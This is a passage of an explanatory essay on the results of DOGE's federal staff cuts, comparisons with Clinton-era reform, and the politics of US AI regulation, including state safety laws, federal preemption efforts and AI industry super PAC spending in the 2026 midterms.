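Chris Edwards, a budget expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the staff reductions save about $41 billion a year. That is just over 2% of the deficit, which he told The Center Square the reductions "really hardly affected". Edwards favours smaller government and approves of many of the cuts, so his estimate is hard to dismiss as hostile. Some of the cuts may also have lost the government money. Moynihan cites an inspector general's finding that cuts at the tax agency reduced what it collected from wealthy tax evaders.

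### Staff cuts and what remained

The workforce did shrink, with staff at 22 major agencies falling from 2.27 million at the end of 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026, a drop of 11.3%. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. GAO found that 83% of those who left had retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who took a deferred resignation offer of the kind made in the January email. Formal layoffs made up less than 2% of departures. By October 2026, about one in five government workers had left since Trump's return, according to a Washington Post count reported in Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026), though this includes people whom agencies have since replaced.

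Agencies soon needed to replace some of the lost staff. They filled 20,600 of the jobs vacated under the deferred resignation programs, according to an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on improving government (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). The government's personnel office disputed this, saying that agencies had not replaced about 85% of those who left. But the two figures agree, since 20,600 is about 15% of the nearly 140,000 people who accepted deferred resignation. Agencies often filled the jobs at more junior levels, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*.

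The remaining shortages were uneven. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that by August people were leaving the government at about the usual rate and hiring was about a quarter below normal. But the Department of Veterans Affairs had hired six disability claims examiners in eight months, instead of the usual 1,000 or so.

DOGE's temporary organisation ended on schedule in July 2026. The permanent U.S. DOGE Service still exists. Moynihan thinks it is inactive, but its acting administrator said in June that it was "largely continuing that same mission" as the old Digital Service. Several DOGE veterans moved to the National Design Studio, which redesigns government websites. So the remnants of DOGE are closer to the helpful attitude O'Mara described than DOGE was at its height. The White House budget director said he had no plans for a closing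 report. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been "a little bit successful" and that he would not do it again.

### The Clinton-era alternative

Bill Clinton also cut the federal workforce, through Reinventing Government, a programme Al Gore led from 1993. Fortune (2025) reports that hundreds of thousands of employees left over Clinton's eight years, and that he was the only president since the 1950s under whom the federal workforce shrank. Trump's administration made a cut of similar size in one year.

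The Foundation for American Innovation describes the Clinton programme as a comprehensive plan to make the bureaucracy more entrepreneurial, with staff cuts as one part. Elaine Kamarck, Gore's senior policy adviser, told Florida Politics that her team had worked slowly and collaboratively, and put the total savings at $146 billion. She helped run the programme, so her estimate deserves some of the same caution as DOGE's own, and experts still disagree about whether the cuts saved money or moved costs elsewhere in the budget. A veteran of the programme writes for Brookings that its leaders chose the slow approach because they feared that government would malfunction.

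DOGE's defenders reply that ordinary reform had already failed. The American Conservative argued that Gore achieved little because he asked the people responsible for waste to find it, while Musk assumed those employees were the problem and had the power to remove them. In the Wall Street Journal commentary *Trump and Musk Share the Founder's Mindset*, Arthur Herman argues more broadly that a managerial approach to the presidency cannot bring radical change.

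Niskanen Center's *The ghosts of government reform* concludes that Al Gore's eight-year programme to reinvent government in the 1990s left the government with the same problems. John Kamensky, Gore's deputy on the programme, acknowledges its failures and missed opportunities in an interview with Statecraft. But the failure of slow reform doesn't show that fast reform works. By moving quickly, DOGE got people out of the government before opponents could organise, but it did much less to change what the law requires the government to do.

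Some conservatives reached a similar conclusion. The Washington Examiner's *What did DOGE accomplish?* blames the White House and congressional Republicans for avoiding the hard work of fiscal reform. Edwards had warned in 2025 that without Congress "none of these changes DOGE wants to make will be permanent". Foreign aid was an exception because Congress did approve cuts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that State Department spending over four months was 27% lower than a year earlier. When Trump tried to reduce Voice of America to the legal minimum, a federal judge ordered the government to keep paying for it.

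## Who sets AI policy

O'Mara has said a fair amount about which companies will profit from AI but very little about who should write the rules for it. Her own list of interviews, *Speaking & media*, runs to November 2025 and has no titles about AI regulation. She doesn't seem to have taken up the subject in 2026 either. Her history of earlier technologies has implications for AI policy, but she has not drawn most of them herself.

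### The AI boom and the internet boom

O'Mara's main piece on AI is "Big Tech, But Bigger", an essay that the commentary site Project Syndicate published in March 2024. O'Mara (2024) begins with a November 1991 issue of Time magazine about California's weak economy, political strife, fires and earthquakes. The commercial internet later lifted the tech industry out of that slump, and the essay's summary compares the AI boom to that recovery. But according to the summary, the internet "fundamentally disrupted" the industry, while AI should make the biggest companies stronger than ever.

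She gave a reason for this in February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot reportedly built for a fraction of what its competitors spent. In Marketplace's *Will DeepSeek disrupt American AI’s first-mover advantage?* (2025), the host asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic might fade as Netscape had. O'Mara replied that AI start-ups differ from Netscape because they need the large tech companies' money and data centres. If so, the start-ups' success also strengthens those companies.

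O'Mara did not think the incumbents were safe, since "every firm eventually becomes a dinosaur". She called their spending on AI unsustainable, financially and in its use of energy, and thought DeepSeek might point to another way. The incumbents have since spent much more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. Such spending makes the field harder to enter without a very rich backer, but it doesn't refute her, because companies can keep up unsustainable spending for years.

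O'Mara lists a July 2025 episode of the Seattle podcast *Booming*, "Is AI the new electricity?", among her appearances. KUOW's *Booming* page attributes the comparison in the title to Brad Smith of Microsoft, not to O'Mara.

### What Washington decided in the 1990s

O'Mara told KQED that leaving all the power with "a few companies and a few people" would kill innovation, but having policymakers take part and set the terms of the debate would not. She was talking about rule-making in general, and only the host mentioned AI, so applying her argument to AI is an inference.

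The history of government contracts and the 1956 decree supports the first half of her argument. The second half is harder to defend for AI, which has advanced extremely quickly while a handful of companies built the leading models. Those companies compete, though, so a true monopoly might still slow progress. O'Mara makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves, in her interview with the Scholars Strategy Network. She says companies exist to serve their shareholders, so the public sector has to act as a "countervailing force".

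O'Mara accepts, up to a point, the objection that Washington left the internet alone and the internet flourished. In July 2019 she wrote a New York Times piece called "Letting the Internet Regulate Itself Was a Good Idea — In the 1990s."

Congress passed the most important law in 1996, when lawmakers were mainly worried about children finding pornography online. The Communications Decency Act included a provision, now known as Section 230, that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The Clinton administration set out its wider policy the next year in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a White House paper whose first principle was that "the private sector should lead". The paper opposed new taxes on internet commerce and called for markets, not governments, to choose technical standards. It also said that the rules for telephones, radio and television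 might not fit the internet. Government would still protect competition and prevent fraud, but on privacy the administration supported self-regulation. Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997).

Eighteen agencies worked on the framework under Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner, with input from many businesses and trade associations. A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reports that Magaziner described the result as a commitment by government not to act. This complicates O'Mara's phrase about policymakers in the room, because they were there in 1997 and decided to leave most of the rules to companies. Officials' willingness to overrule the industry when its interests differ from the public's matters more than their presence.

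O'Mara thinks deference made sense then because internet companies were small, "Davids" beside the telecom giants. In 1994 the internet had about 25 million users and 3,000 websites, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. The writer, who worked on the early rules, now admits, "We missed a lot." O'Mara notes that Mark Zuckerberg was in sixth grade when the 1996 law passed.

Three things had changed by the time O'Mara gave the interview in 2021. Tech had gone from being a separate industry that made things for people's desks to being part of almost every business. Google and Facebook had learned to make money by tracking what people did online and selling advertising based on it. Social networks designed to sell advertising had become places for political argument, where anger was the best way to hold people's attention. O'Mara dates the turning point to the 2016 election. She now wants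 rules on what data companies may collect, as well as on how they protect it, and a fairer balance with an industry that has "too much of the power and too much of the knowledge".

One can infer from the same reasoning that Washington should not treat AI as it treated the early internet, because the main AI developers are either giant companies already or depend on them.

The R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wants to repeat the approach of the late 1990s so that AI can bring similar economic growth and better public health. Larry Sonsini, a lawyer who advised Netscape and Google, told the Daily Journal that light regulation had been necessary for the internet's growth. O'Mara would probably agree with Sonsini, so the dispute is over whether AI companies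 resemble the start-ups of 1997. Her evidence about capital and data centres is good, at least for companies building the most advanced models. It is weaker for the many small firms that build products on those models, and broad regulation could hurt these firms most.

### Trump's AI policy

The Daily Journal also reported that most experts thought governments were unlikely to regulate AI as lightly as they had regulated the internet. The Trump administration nevertheless tried to regulate it lightly. Trump signed an order in January 2025 to remove barriers to AI development, and he made David Sacks, one of his prominent Silicon Valley donors, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked part-time and kept his position at his venture capital firm. In July he and two other officials presented the AI Action Plan, which listed more than 90 measures to speed up AI development,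 build data centres and export American AI. The plan also proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome AI laws.

Sacks's appointment is the clearest example of the concentrated influence O'Mara warns about, because an investor in the industry was helping to write its rules. His effect on policy is less clear, since Trump had promised during the campaign to limit AI regulation and might have adopted much the same plan without him.

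Many tech companies also wanted federal preemption, meaning national law or policy that would override state AI laws, but Congress refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump sought a similar result by executive order, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the policy still depended on judges or Congress.

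The Senate vote is strong evidence that tech leaders do not set AI policy by themselves. Even with a sympathetic president and a former investor's colleague in the White House, they won only one vote. The December order shows that losing in Congress did not end their influence, because the White House could pursue the same goal by other means.

Dispatches, a magazine very critical of Trump, reported that by March 2026 he had accepted some regulation on the issues that most worried the public before the midterm elections. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) describes a similar change among tech leaders. They first believed they didn't need government, then that they could demolish it. Now they use it where they can and "appease it where they must".

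O'Mara's history casts doubt on the first stage of that account. The magazine cites Robert Noyce of Intel as an early tech leader who regarded Washington as irrelevant, but he had already helped found Fairchild, which depended on government contracts, and he later led the chip industry's lobby. Silicon Valley has long used government where it helps, but appeasing it is newer and suggests that tech leaders think politicians could now do them real harm.

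### State laws and bills in Congress

States kept enacting AI laws after Trump's December order. California had already enacted a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, about a week after the order. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

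These laws are the best evidence for O'Mara's view that public rule-making and innovation can coexist, but the evidence is early because the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027. The industry also influenced what the states passed. The New York legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but after companies objected, the final law set the limit at $1 million.

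Congress has passed few of the technology bills its members have proposed. In 2021, O'Mara was hopeful about five House bills on the power of large tech companies. The bills drew heavily on academic research, but only one, on merger filing fees, became law. Members of both parties now want to change Section 230, partly because algorithms choose so much of what people see. Representative Ro Khanna told Fox News that "the First Amendment doesn't protect an algorithm." Senator Ron Wyden, who warned in 1996 that censorship could spoil the internet's promise, remains wary of regulating speech. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI systems, but it has not become law.

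O'Mara said in 2021 that both parties agreed tech needed regulating, but that "the devil is always in the details". That is still a fair description of Congress five years later. When Congress does nothing, tech companies keep making most of the decisions, which suits the ones that oppose regulation.

### The AI super PACs

AI companies and investors also spent heavily to influence the next congressional elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants a single national policy instead of separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safety rules, received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

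The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's AI bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Losing candidates often speak well of a defeat, but the race did draw attention to AI regulation, and an industry that wanted less of that attention can't have been pleased.

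The networks were more careful in the general election. By 29 October, when The Intercept published its analysis, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change to a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left. It had also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

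Much of the money AI super PACs spent went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it is a rival of Leading the Future and had an interest in describing them that way.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. White later found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the super PACs won every race that was already safe, but that most of their money in competitive races backed losers.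 Because these figures combine the two industries, they can't show how AI money did by itself. If The Intercept's 5% is roughly right, crypto groups probably accounted for most of the losses in close general election races.

The results don't show that voters rejected the AI industry's money in particular, either. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republican candidates would have lost many of these races whoever paid for their advertisements. But AI did matter in some places. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about AI data centres helped Democrats win key races. The data centres gave voters there a local, visible reason to care about AI, which would have been hard to overcome with advertising.

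A super PAC can also influence politicians without winning many elections. Legislators who saw $21.3 million spent on one primary might hesitate before sponsoring the next AI bill. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat can buy goodwill with someone who is certain to be in Congress, even if it doesn't affect the result.

O'Mara observed in 2021 that the largest tech companies did not all want the same things from Washington. The fight between Leading the Future and Public First Action is a clear example. But O'Mara has in mind a public force to counter the industry's power, and state legislatures and angry voters come much closer to that than money from one AI company does.

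### The case for industry influence

O'Mara concedes that Congress is ignorant about technology. This is a bigger problem with AI, which is harder to understand than most earlier technologies. People who work at AI companies know things that legislators don't, and the companies hold much of the information about what their models can do. Officials who refused to listen to them would write worse rules.

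But companies do not always use their expertise consistently. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Governments can also find experts outside the companies. O'Mara praised the Biden administration for hiring the legal scholars Tim Wu and Lina Khan, and California's governor asked a group of academics for a report on AI policy before signing the state's law. It seems sensible to let companies give evidence but not decide policy.

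The industry's allies argue most forcefully from competition with China. If Chinese companies are close behind, the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses by adopting rules that slow American companies. AI Now says this reasoning treats any restraint on corporate power as unpatriotic, and replies that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. This reply is a stronger argument against subsidizing the largest companies than against the worry about delay, since even a well-designed rule can take engineers' time.

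O'Mara told Marketplace that DeepSeek reminded her of Silicon Valley's struggle with government-subsidised Japanese chipmakers. She did not say what the comparison meant for AI regulation. One could infer that foreign competition is a reason for more government involvement, since American chipmakers responded to it by asking Washington for help. The precedent also favours the companies in one respect, because they explained the problem to officials and proposed what to do about it.

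One might also infer from the 1956 decree that Washington could help smaller AI companies by making the largest ones share their technology, though O'Mara has not proposed this. By her own account, AI start-ups mostly lack computing power, which a free licence would not give them, so there is reason to doubt that sharing would work as well as it did for Bell's patents.

Finally, companies object to the cost of following different rules in different states. This complaint is reasonable, since a small company selling an AI product nationwide may struggle to keep track of fifty legislatures. Some critics of Trump's approach share the complaint. TechRadar's *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* opposes withholding money from states but wants a compromise that works consistently across them.

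The complaint is much weaker for the laws on advanced AI in California and New York. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and these companies can afford lawyers. The two states set different deadlines for reporting safety incidents, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both.
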